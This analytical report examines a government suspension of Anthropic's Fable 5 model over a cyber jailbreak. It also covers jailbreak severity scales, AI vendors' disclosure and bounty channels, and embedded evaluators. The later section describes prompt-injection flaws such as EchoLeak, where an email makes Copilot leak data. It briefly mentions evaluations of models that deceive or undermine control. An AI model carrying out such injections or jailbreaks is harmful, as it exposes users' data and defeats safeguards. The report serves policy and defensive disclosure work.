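Anthropic said in a statement on the night of the order that a "narrow potential jailbreak" should not be cause for recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks of this kind, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed showed a few minor software flaws that were already public. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute to govern this through a transparent process based on technical facts.

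About 100 security professionals took Anthropic's side in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. They wrote that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order took a useful tool from defenders. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cites several people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the company was mainly worried about "proofs of concept", small programs that demonstrate a flaw. Security teams use these programs to understand and repair flaws, but attackers can build on the same code.

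The two accounts of the refusal can both be true. Anthropic thought the finding was minor and declined to withdraw the model over it, and officials took this as a refusal to act. Nobody could build and test a new safeguard in 90 minutes, so the choice that Sacks described amounted to a demand for withdrawal. Anthropic could have voluntarily paused Fable 5 for a few days while government testers checked the report, which would probably have done it less harm than what followed. But it had little time to consider this and, by its own account, was given no explanation of the threat.

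The press reported that officials then insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. If so, Anthropic could not have met the demand. In the same month, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can resist every possible prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. The institute is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

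Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but talks ended on Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place. Two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a shared way of judging how serious a jailbreak is.

### Whether weaker models could do the same

The dispute depended largely on whether the jailbreak gave users anything they could not get elsewhere. Amazon's researchers reported getting Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models and reported that many less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It named eight models that had tried to write the exploit code, and all eight succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small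 models.

Anthropic had a lot at stake in this result. It had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares, and Herrera and Nolan described the controls as an existential threat to the company. Its test is therefore much more credible if someone else has checked it.

The outside support is indirect. Moussouris read Amazon's findings and judged the government's response far out of line with them. She said the researchers had asked for the kind of help that defenders routinely need. According to a report quoted by Willison (2026), she told a journalist that Anthropic was not paying her. The open letter also lists several models as able to review code in a similar way, including GPT-5.5 and the same Kimi model. Her assessment and the letter are expert opinions about what other models can do. Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the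 government, but it names no outside body that repeated the comparison.

The test was also limited to the flaws in Amazon's report, which were simple. It shows that Fable 5 did nothing special with them, but officials were worried about what the model could do with flaws that weaker models miss, which the test did not measure. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Moussouris's description fits this, but matching Amazon's results on other models cannot prove it.

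Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. Anthropic says the researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, the department had withdrawn a model whose original safeguards its own experts rated very highly. However, the wording is Anthropic's, and strong safeguards can still have a gap.

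In July, FAR.AI, a safety organisation that tests models for many developers, separately estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack. The testers found no universal jailbreak of either model that would cost an attacker less than about $14,000, whereas less than $300 was enough to break Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5. This supports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 is unusually well protected, but the results came out four weeks after the model's return, and a search for universal jailbreaks is weak evidence about narrow ones. Surviving the test also doesn't prove that a model has no universal jailbreak. Within a week, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, and his co-author cited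 one for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The fix and what it cost

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise and block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model's answer may lack the detail an attacker would need. Resilient Cyber says CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's announcement says only that CAISI tested the safeguards and thought them strong. The figure covers only that technique and does not show how well the classifier would block variations of it.

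The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so outsiders cannot judge whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. Fable 5 was already the company's most cautious model in this respect, and security professionals had joked about its refusals on launch day. The Resilient Cyber article describes running into the safeguards while using Fable 5 to look for academic papers on jailbreaks.

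Moussouris had said that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was right about the harm to defenders, but whether the fix was meaningful depends on what it was supposed to achieve. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says can find the same flaws. If Anthropic's own test is correct, the fix took very little away from attackers, though it gave the government a specific improvement to cite when it lifted the order.

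In a later post, Anthropic set out what the classifiers should block. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited uses**, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, which help attackers far more than defenders.
- **High-risk dual uses**, such as penetration testing and writing exploits, which professionals do every day but which Fable 5 blocks because it cannot tell who is asking.
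- **Low-risk dual uses**, such as finding flaws that other models can already find. Fable 5 allows many of these and blocks a large fraction as a safety margin.
- **Benign uses**, such as debugging and installing patches, which it blocks only by mistake.

Anthropic described the behaviour in Amazon's report as a borderline case involving routine defensive work. Most of it fits the low-risk category. The exploit demonstration fits less well, because Anthropic puts exploit development in the high-risk category and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The company again argues that every model it tested could write the same code. That is a good argument that the harm was small, but the safeguards still let through a type of output they were supposed to stop.

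When the controls ended, Anthropic made several commitments in addition to the classifier. It said it would give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, and take part in a new federal clearinghouse for software flaws. It also opened a programme for outsiders to report jailbreaks of Fable 5 and began setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

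### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In June, neither side could cite an agreed measure of the jailbreak's severity. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
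| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | On how many offensive tasks does it work? | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns it into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
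| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

The grader adds up the four scores, and the total gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

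Graders can use their judgement to raise the calculated level but not to lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of when they might raise it: the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in its own right, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; no fix is likely soon; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known ones. The first example makes up for a weakness of adding scores together. A narrow, unreliable and secret technique gets a low total even if its single result is disastrous.

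*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) summarises worked examples. In one, a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. In another, a textbook example of a common web attack is rated CJS-0.

In Anthropic's most instructive hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model and it finds Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021.

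1. **In December 2021, before anyone else can find the flaw.** Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found it. The capability gain is large, the grader goes on to score the other three axes, and the jailbreak comes out as severe.
2. **Today.** The flaw is famous and every scanner detects it. The capability gain is zero, so the grader stops there and records CJS-0.

The model did the same thing in both cases. The grade fell because the tools available to everyone else had improved.

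Under the same rule, the Fable 5 dispute would be settled in Anthropic's favour if weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, because the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. Anthropic has thus written its main argument from June into the scale. This does not make the rule wrong, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to an attacker's abilities does little harm. But whoever chooses the comparison models and the test tasks largely determines the grade. The ban on lowering a level does little to stop a grader from setting the capability gain too low in the first place.

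The CJS scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to the danger already posed by existing tools. If one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of every similar model become less severe on the scale, even though attackers as a whole are better off. The scale would therefore be a poor guide to the total danger.

### Criticism and the November revision

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want similar ones for other catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, but they object to AI companies doing the grading. They point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand testing, which gives them a reason to understate a successful jailbreak. Publishing the CJS criteria helps, because an outside expert can now dispute a grade. They would add a right of appeal to an independent expert, with published statistics on how often a company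 overrules the expert.

Resilient Cyber makes a similar complaint about ownership and suggests giving the work to an independent standards group such as OWASP, a software security non-profit. OWASP has been drafting its own scoring system for AI flaws, which covers more than jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of that project and so is not neutral, but the founding members also include representatives of Anthropic and Google.

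The article also criticises the CJS scale for not accounting for where a model is running. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an AI agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. The pacemaker flaws showed that CVSS base scores have the same limitation, and organisations misused those scores for years by treating severity as risk. According to Resilient Cyber, CISA has since stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a method that also accounts for whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and how exposed the affected system is.

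CNAS had proposed a different set of axes on 26 June, a few days before Anthropic outlined its own. Three of them roughly match parts of the CJS scale: how many kinds of request a jailbreak works on, how dangerous the results are, and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The fourth, "depth", is whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in a long conversation or an extended autonomous task. The CJS scale has no separate axis for this, although a jailbreak that keeps working throughout a long autonomous task could do far more damage. CNAS also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to grade jailbreaks. That would remove the vendor's conflict of interest, but after the events of June, Anthropic might not regard the government as neutral either.

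In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the rating grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble the first three CJS axes. A scale backed by the whole association would make it less likely that each company ends up with its own, which Resilient Cyber had warned against, but AI companies would still have written the scale used to judge their own products.

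## How AI companies receive jailbreak reports

When Amazon's researchers jailbroke Fable 5, their employer could call Anthropic and then the White House. Most people who find jailbreaks have no such contacts and must use whatever channel the vendor offers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay selected people to look for jailbreaks that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, on condition that they keep their findings secret. Anthropic also accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 from anyone. It doesn't pay for these reports, but its rules on publishing them are looser. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

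| Channel | Who may report | Payment | What the finder may publish | Warning other vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $50,000 | Nothing, under the NDA | No stated exception to the NDA |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $25,000 in 2025 | Nothing without Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Findings, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Allowed |
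| Anthropic's email addresses for jailbreaks | Anyone | None promised | No clear rule for jailbreaks | Apparently allowed |
| Google | Users, through feedback buttons and a legal form | None | No terms for jailbreaks | No terms for jailbreaks |
| Meta | Nobody, under its disclosure programme | None | No terms for jailbreaks | No terms for jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI | Anyone, by email | None | No terms for jailbreaks | No terms for jailbreaks |

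### The paid programmes

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems in its products (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty excluded jailbreaks, and OpenAI told researchers interested in them to apply to its occasional private campaigns. One of these, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), began in April and tested biological safeguards. OpenAI invited people it already trusted and took applications from others. Participants had to find one universal jailbreak that would get GPT-5.5 to answer all five of OpenAI's test questions on biology. The first to succeed would receive $25,000, and OpenAI could pay less for partial success.

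In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants state their name, affiliation and experience, and sign an NDA if accepted. Under the April terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." The terms gave no end date for this secrecy and no exception for warning a government or another vendor whose model had the same weakness. OpenAI promised the full reward only to the first winner, so someone who found a different universal jailbreak a day later might have earned nothing and still been unable to talk about it.

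Anthropic's bounty, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, grew out of an invitation-only programme. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 and gave participants access to unreleased safeguards. In a second round the next year, it raised the maximum to $25,000, invited earlier participants first and again had them test an unreleased system. HackerOne helped run both rounds. Some secrecy is justified because a participant who described the safeguards before launch would give attackers a head start.

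But Anthropic's restrictions last well beyond the launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a rule against disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones) outside of the Program without express consent". A participant can't even say that a jailbreak once existed unless Anthropic agrees. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that neither company's NDA clearly allows a finder to warn other vendors. Other vendors most need to hear about the most dangerous findings, because a universal jailbreak often works on several companies' models.

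Both companies grade the submissions themselves. OpenAI published its pass mark of five answered questions, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave say participants in either programme can't see the detailed criteria. Each company therefore decides whether a jailbreak counts, pays for it and controls whether anyone else hears of it. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that participants would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected their work. One said the subject matched their interests but that signing an NDA was "a lot to ask".

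### Anthropic's open channels

Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 differently. When it restored the model in July, it opened a HackerOne programme where researchers can submit these jailbreaks for review. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone may take part without an NDA, finders may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and they may report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors. This is close to ordinary coordinated disclosure, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention no deadline after which a finder could publish without Anthropic's agreement.

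They attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the government had just suspended Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak and Anthropic needed to show that it could handle reports properly. The timing supports this explanation, but the subject matter also differs. Someone can repair a software flaw that a jailbroken model finds, whereas instructions for a weapon stay dangerous after the vendor has blocked the jailbreak. This justifies keeping the model's answers secret for longer in biology than in cybersecurity. It doesn't explain why a finder isn't allowed to say that a jailbreak existed and that the vendor fixed it.

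The cyber programme doesn't pay, so a finder's reward is mostly credit and knowing that Anthropic took the report seriously. Anthropic's draft severity scale could weaken this incentive. A jailbreak gets no points for discoverability if a trusted finder keeps it confidential, and full points if it is already public. That makes sense as a measure of current danger, but the same jailbreak can get a higher grade because its finder posted it online, which gives a finder who wants a high grade a small reason to be less discreet.

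People can also report jailbreaks to Anthropic by email. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic welcomes such reports and asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to tell each company separately. Its public bounty terms, updated in May 2026, exclude jailbreaks from payment but give another address for reporting them. Because Anthropic, at least, provides an address, Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate the problem when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to take a weapons-related jailbreak.

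The sender's protection is much less clear. In both documents, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and not to sue researchers who follow the rules, but both were written for software flaws. The disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of models, which is how people find jailbreaks, so a careful lawyer might advise a finder not to rely on the safe harbor. Anthropic also says it fully supports a researcher's right to publish, but it asks researchers to reveal nothing until they have heard from it in writing. Because there is no deadline, Anthropic could delay publication indefinitely, although it says it wants only to coordinate the timing.

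Anthropic's position on warning competitors is contradictory. In both documents, it promises to "never attempt to restrict" reports of similar flaws in other companies' services, but the wording that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote from its weapons bounty appears to restrict such reports. A participant who had signed the NDA would take a risk by relying on the more generous promise on a public web page.

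### Why other companies exclude jailbreaks

Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which makes a disclosure programme the wrong tool. A bug bounty works best when each report leads to a definite repair, but a jailbreak often results from a general weakness that the vendor can't fix by changing a few lines of code. OpenAI seems to share some of this thinking, since its public safety bounty will consider problems outside the listed categories if they could directly harm users and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

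A vendor can make use of a single jailbreak report, though Google is right that one report will not fix the general weakness. Anthropic had an imperfect fix for Amazon's technique within three weeks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Google's long-term work may be the better solution, but it would go faster with real jailbreaks to study.

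A more practical objection is that an open programme could attract many trivial reports. People use the word "jailbreak" for getting a chatbot to swear, and OpenAI excludes cases where a model is only rude or repeats what a search engine would find. Anthropic warns in its public bounty for software flaws that it may close theoretical reports written by AI. Sorting submissions takes skilled staff, particularly when the sender claims to have obtained dangerous biological information. But the vendor could deal with this by publishing a high threshold for what it will review, as OpenAI did with its five questions.

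Google directs people to the reporting tools in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but receives no acknowledgement and can't see whether anyone acted on it. Google also has a form for reporting unlawful content, where it warns that a report may lead to no action. Both tools are designed for complaints about a particular answer and give a finder no way to explain a method that works on many requests, which is the information an engineer would need.

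Barton-Cooper and Gleave report only Google's stated reason. They say the Meta, Google and SpaceXAI programmes concentrate on conventional problems such as stolen company data and access to other users' accounts. In its bounty terms, SpaceXAI asks for "model issues" to be sent to a safety email address. Finders who report to these companies sign no bounty NDA, so they are freer to publish or warn others than OpenAI's participants are. They also get no promise that the company won't ban them for breaking its terms of use.

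Google and SpaceXAI also did much worse than Anthropic and OpenAI in FAR.AI's July test of how much a jailbreak costs. Four models are too few to show that bounties caused the difference, and a company that spends heavily on safeguards is likely to pay for outside testing too. Gleave also runs FAR.AI, so the test is not independent of the campaign for better reporting. Still, Google and SpaceXAI appear to be the least interested in receiving jailbreak reports, even though they have the most to learn from them.

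The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in its summer 2026 index. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with jailbreak bounties, got the same grade, while Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. The grade covers much more than reporting channels, so it is a poor measure of how a company treats people who find flaws.

### How much secrecy a jailbreak needs

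Few people in this dispute want finders to post powerful jailbreaks immediately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that an unfixed jailbreak is too dangerous to publish and that an NDA can help keep it secret. They object that current NDAs cover too much and never expire, so the agreements protect companies' reputations after the danger to the public has mostly passed.

They propose that an NDA should permanently protect the full prompts and harmful answers. After a fix, or after a reasonable period without one, the finder could describe the work in general terms. The NDA would also let finders tell governments and other affected vendors. Any company could make these changes without waiting for the industry to set up a shared body.

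This seems a sensible compromise. Even a general description could tell attackers where to look, and a slightly altered jailbreak may still work, so it makes sense for the vendor to review the text before publication. Those risks are a weak reason to hide how many jailbreak reports the vendor has received or how long it took to fix the problems. If a variation might still work on a competitor's model, the competitor also needs to know. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members to share some of this kind of information, but outsiders can't tell how often they do.

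Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and reviewed Amazon's findings for Anthropic in June, asks why anyone would promise secrecy just to tell a company about its own flaws, when the company might not even pay. OpenAI's $50,000 may be reason enough for a professional tester who doesn't need publicity. It is less attractive to an academic, whose career depends on publishing, or to someone who mainly wants to warn the public.

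Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want bounties to run all year, because some have lasted only a month or two and covered a single product. OpenAI had largely done this for biology before they published in August. Its programme became permanent in July, but it kept the NDA and still covered only selected models.

Companies also have to decide who can take part in their reporting programmes. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency that also asked researchers for their views on this. The agency thought open programmes bring in more varied reports, while invitation-only ones "make it easier to manage risks". It suggested combining the two by letting anyone report and giving trusted testers extra access. Parsons works for Intigriti, a company that sells both kinds of bounty programme. He points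 out that people with the right skills are scarce, which favours invitation-only programmes, but that many researchers learn those skills in open ones.

Anthropic roughly follows the combined model, though its rules differ by type of danger. Someone who finds a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 can report it through an open programme with fairly clear terms, while someone who finds a biological one must either apply to a confidential bounty or send an email with no guarantee of a reply.

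### The unanswered report to SpaceXAI

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the address SpaceXAI's bounty terms list for problems with its models. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon capable of mass destruction. He received only an automated reply.

This is one finder's account, from an article in favor of reform, and it doesn't establish whether SpaceXAI read the email or quietly fixed the problem. But a report this serious should have received at least a short personal reply within the few days that CISA recommends for ordinary software flaws. Barton-Cooper mentioned his report publicly about nine months later, roughly three times the usual 90-day embargo, and didn't reveal the method.

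Barton-Cooper had used the official channel and kept the details secret, and he received no payment, credit or confirmation that the danger was over. Someone who had posted the jailbreak on social media would probably have got a faster response from the company, but would also have given the method to everyone else. Vendors that ignore careful finders encourage them to be less careful. MedSec's Justine Bone defended bypassing St. Jude by predicting that the company would bury a private report. Future finders who make the same argument can cite Barton-Cooper's experience, at least against one company.

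Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer who documents a model's risks creates a record that could help people sue it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 in favour of a bill to limit claims for mass harm caused by advanced AI as evidence that companies worry about liability. OpenAI retreated from that position after a public backlash, and Anthropic opposed the bill from the start.

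The theory is plausible but doesn't fit this case very well. The finder had a dated email and an automatic acknowledgement, so SpaceXAI could not easily deny receiving the warning. Ignoring it might look worse in court than investigating it. An understaffed safety team is at least as likely an explanation, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that possibility. Liability could do more to discourage a company from opening a good reporting channel, because the channel would bring in many such warnings.

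### The public claim about Fable 5

Shortly after Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" the model. They posted screenshots of its answers on sensitive subjects and published what they said were its internal instructions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic rejected the claim within days.

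Anthropic said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Some answers may have come from its fallback model, Opus 4.8, although SecurityWeek does not say so. Anthropic also said that a wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous material. Even if the published instructions were genuine, they revealed little, because Anthropic publishes its models' instructions itself. It also doesn't count their exposure as a cybersecurity risk.

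Part of the dispute was about the meaning of "jailbreak". Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. In its view, Pliny had at most overcome the model's own refusals and left the separate classifiers working. Three weeks later, Anthropic published a severity scale that defined jailbreaks more broadly, as ways around a model's safeguards. It listed safety training among those safeguards and said that some jailbreaks unblock only minor misbehaviour. By that definition, Pliny may well have found a jailbreak that did little harm.

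Anthropic's judgement that the result was harmless is credible, since it could compare the screenshots with its own records. But no outside expert resolved the dispute, and the company had just launched a product it promoted as hard to jailbreak. Pliny also gained from making the result sound impressive. Jailbreakers' reputations depend on speed and visibility, and an announcement on launch day attracts attention whether or not the claim is true.

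A confidential bounty offers very little to a jailbreaker who wants to publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers prefer to post on X rather than keep their findings confidential indefinitely. Anthropic had not yet opened its cyber programme when Pliny posted. An open channel that gives public credit after a fix would attract some of these finders. Others would still post first, because coordinating with the vendor takes time and somebody else might announce a jailbreak in the meantime.

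Pliny got a detailed response from Anthropic about a minor or nonexistent problem, while Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply about an apparently grave one. They dealt with different companies, so this doesn't prove that publicity made the difference, but finders will still notice which approach worked. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, like Anthropic itself, raise the worse possibility that a malicious finder will sell a jailbreak on the black market if vendors offer no legitimate and well-paid channel.

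### What embedded evaluators may publish

AI companies have started giving a few outside organisations much broader rights to publish than bounty participants get. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic says it can't publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to examine the information privately, then publish their conclusions and the evidence they can share.

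METR has better terms with Anthropic than a finder has under a bounty NDA. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their publications, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

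A similar clause would solve much of the problem with the bounties. Anthropic trusts METR to criticise it without revealing secrets, yet its weapons bounty stops participants from mentioning a jailbreak that no longer works. METR has more bargaining power than an individual finder, and Anthropic can check six people more thoroughly than hundreds of applicants, but neither difference explains why a finder should need permission to say that a jailbreak existed. Anthropic's other evaluators also have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

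The redactions soon caused a dispute in Britain. METR had reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked for the full text. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* on 4 December, because the missing details could help other developers move faster. White conceded that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

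In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The report concerned the speed of research, not a jailbreak, but readers of a redacted security report would also have to trust the evaluator, much as readers of Bishop Fox's pacemaker report had to trust Carl Livitt. Granting Byrne's request would let a public body check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

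OpenAI made its own agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. A delay can work like an embargo, but it can also push an embarrassing result past a product launch, so its length and the reasons for it matter.

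According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI withheld something important, Apollo could at least tell readers that its assessment was incomplete. Six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Transluce set out in advance what it expected to publish and under what conditions, which makes it easier for outsiders to notice if something is missing.

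These projects mostly concern what models do without an attacker, so they do not replace a channel for jailbreak reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but agreed that the arrangement fell short of the pledge. Even if OpenAI redacts nothing, the assessors can't report problems that the restrictions keep them from seeing.

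## Security flaws in AI products that were handled like software bugs

Coordinated disclosure works much better for flaws in how an AI product handles data or runs commands than for jailbreaks. Since 2024, the people who found several such flaws have reported them privately to vendors, who fixed them before the details became public. This is roughly the order CISA recommends.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, where it can read a user's emails and files. In January 2025 the startup Aim Security told Microsoft that an attacker could steal this data by sending the user an email. The flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak, was a form of prompt injection that did not require the victim to click on anything. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) called it the first known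 "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, a system that can act on its own. Aim's researchers had spent about three months looking for this kind of flaw in Copilot.

Microsoft tried a fix in April but found related problems in May. It completed the patch that month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim published its findings on 11 June, the same day Microsoft released its advisory.

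The embargo lasted about five months, well beyond the usual 90 days. Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, said this was "on the (very) high side". He said it was partly because the flaw was new, so it took time to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Under a strict 90-day deadline, Aim would have published in April, before Microsoft had a complete fix. Waiting was probably right, but it would have looked much worse if an attacker had found the flaw in the meantime.

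Nobody seems to have exploited the Copilot flaw. Microsoft said it had not affected any customers, and CISA listed exploitation as "none" in the CVE record, which is reproduced in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Microsoft is in the best position to know, since Copilot runs on its servers, but outsiders can't check its claim. Running the service also let Microsoft fix the flaw for everyone at once, without customers having to install anything.

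Microsoft still gave the flaw a CVE number, CVE-2025-32711, and marked it as affecting only a hosted service. OpenAI generally doesn't assign numbers to such flaws. A number is useful even when there is no update to install, because a customer's security team can learn from it that the customer's data was once exposed.

Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 (critical) on CVSS, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high). Both scores reflect an attack that was simple, worked over a network, and could expose a lot of confidential data. Microsoft's score was higher because it also judged that the damage could spread beyond the faulty component and that an attacker could alter some data. Even the lower score equals that of the worst pacemaker flaw, although EchoLeak could not directly endanger anyone's life.

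Gruss thought the underlying problem extended far beyond Copilot, because AI agents process trusted instructions and untrusted data together, and that a lasting solution would need either a redesign or extra controls around each agent. Aim was offering such protection to clients, so it had a commercial reason to warn about the problem, but later events support its warning. Microsoft closed one way of stealing data from Copilot in 2025, but in June 2026 The Next Web reported that the security firm Varonis had found three bugs in Copilot's search function. Together, they could have let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and files after a single click.

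### Flaws in coding assistants

Coding assistants often run partly on the developer's own computer, so a vendor may have to persuade users to install an update. Security researchers at Check Point reported three flaws in Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, during 2025. Opening a malicious project could run an attacker's commands or leak a secret key for the developer's Anthropic account. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) gives the full timeline.

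| Flaw class | Reported | Fixed | Days to fix | First public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands run without a clear warning | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | 36 | 29 August 2025 |
| Bypass of user consent | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 19 | 3 October 2025 |
| Theft of an access key | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | 61 | 21 January 2026 |

Anthropic fixed each flaw within 90 days and announced it within about three and a half weeks of the fix. Check Point held back the technical details until 25 February 2026, 59 days after the last fix, which gave users time to update.

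The timeline also supports CISA's advice to let the people who find a flaw check the fix. Check Point worked with Anthropic on the first fix, which added a clearer warning for users. Its researchers then looked for a way around the new warning and reported one eight days after that fix.

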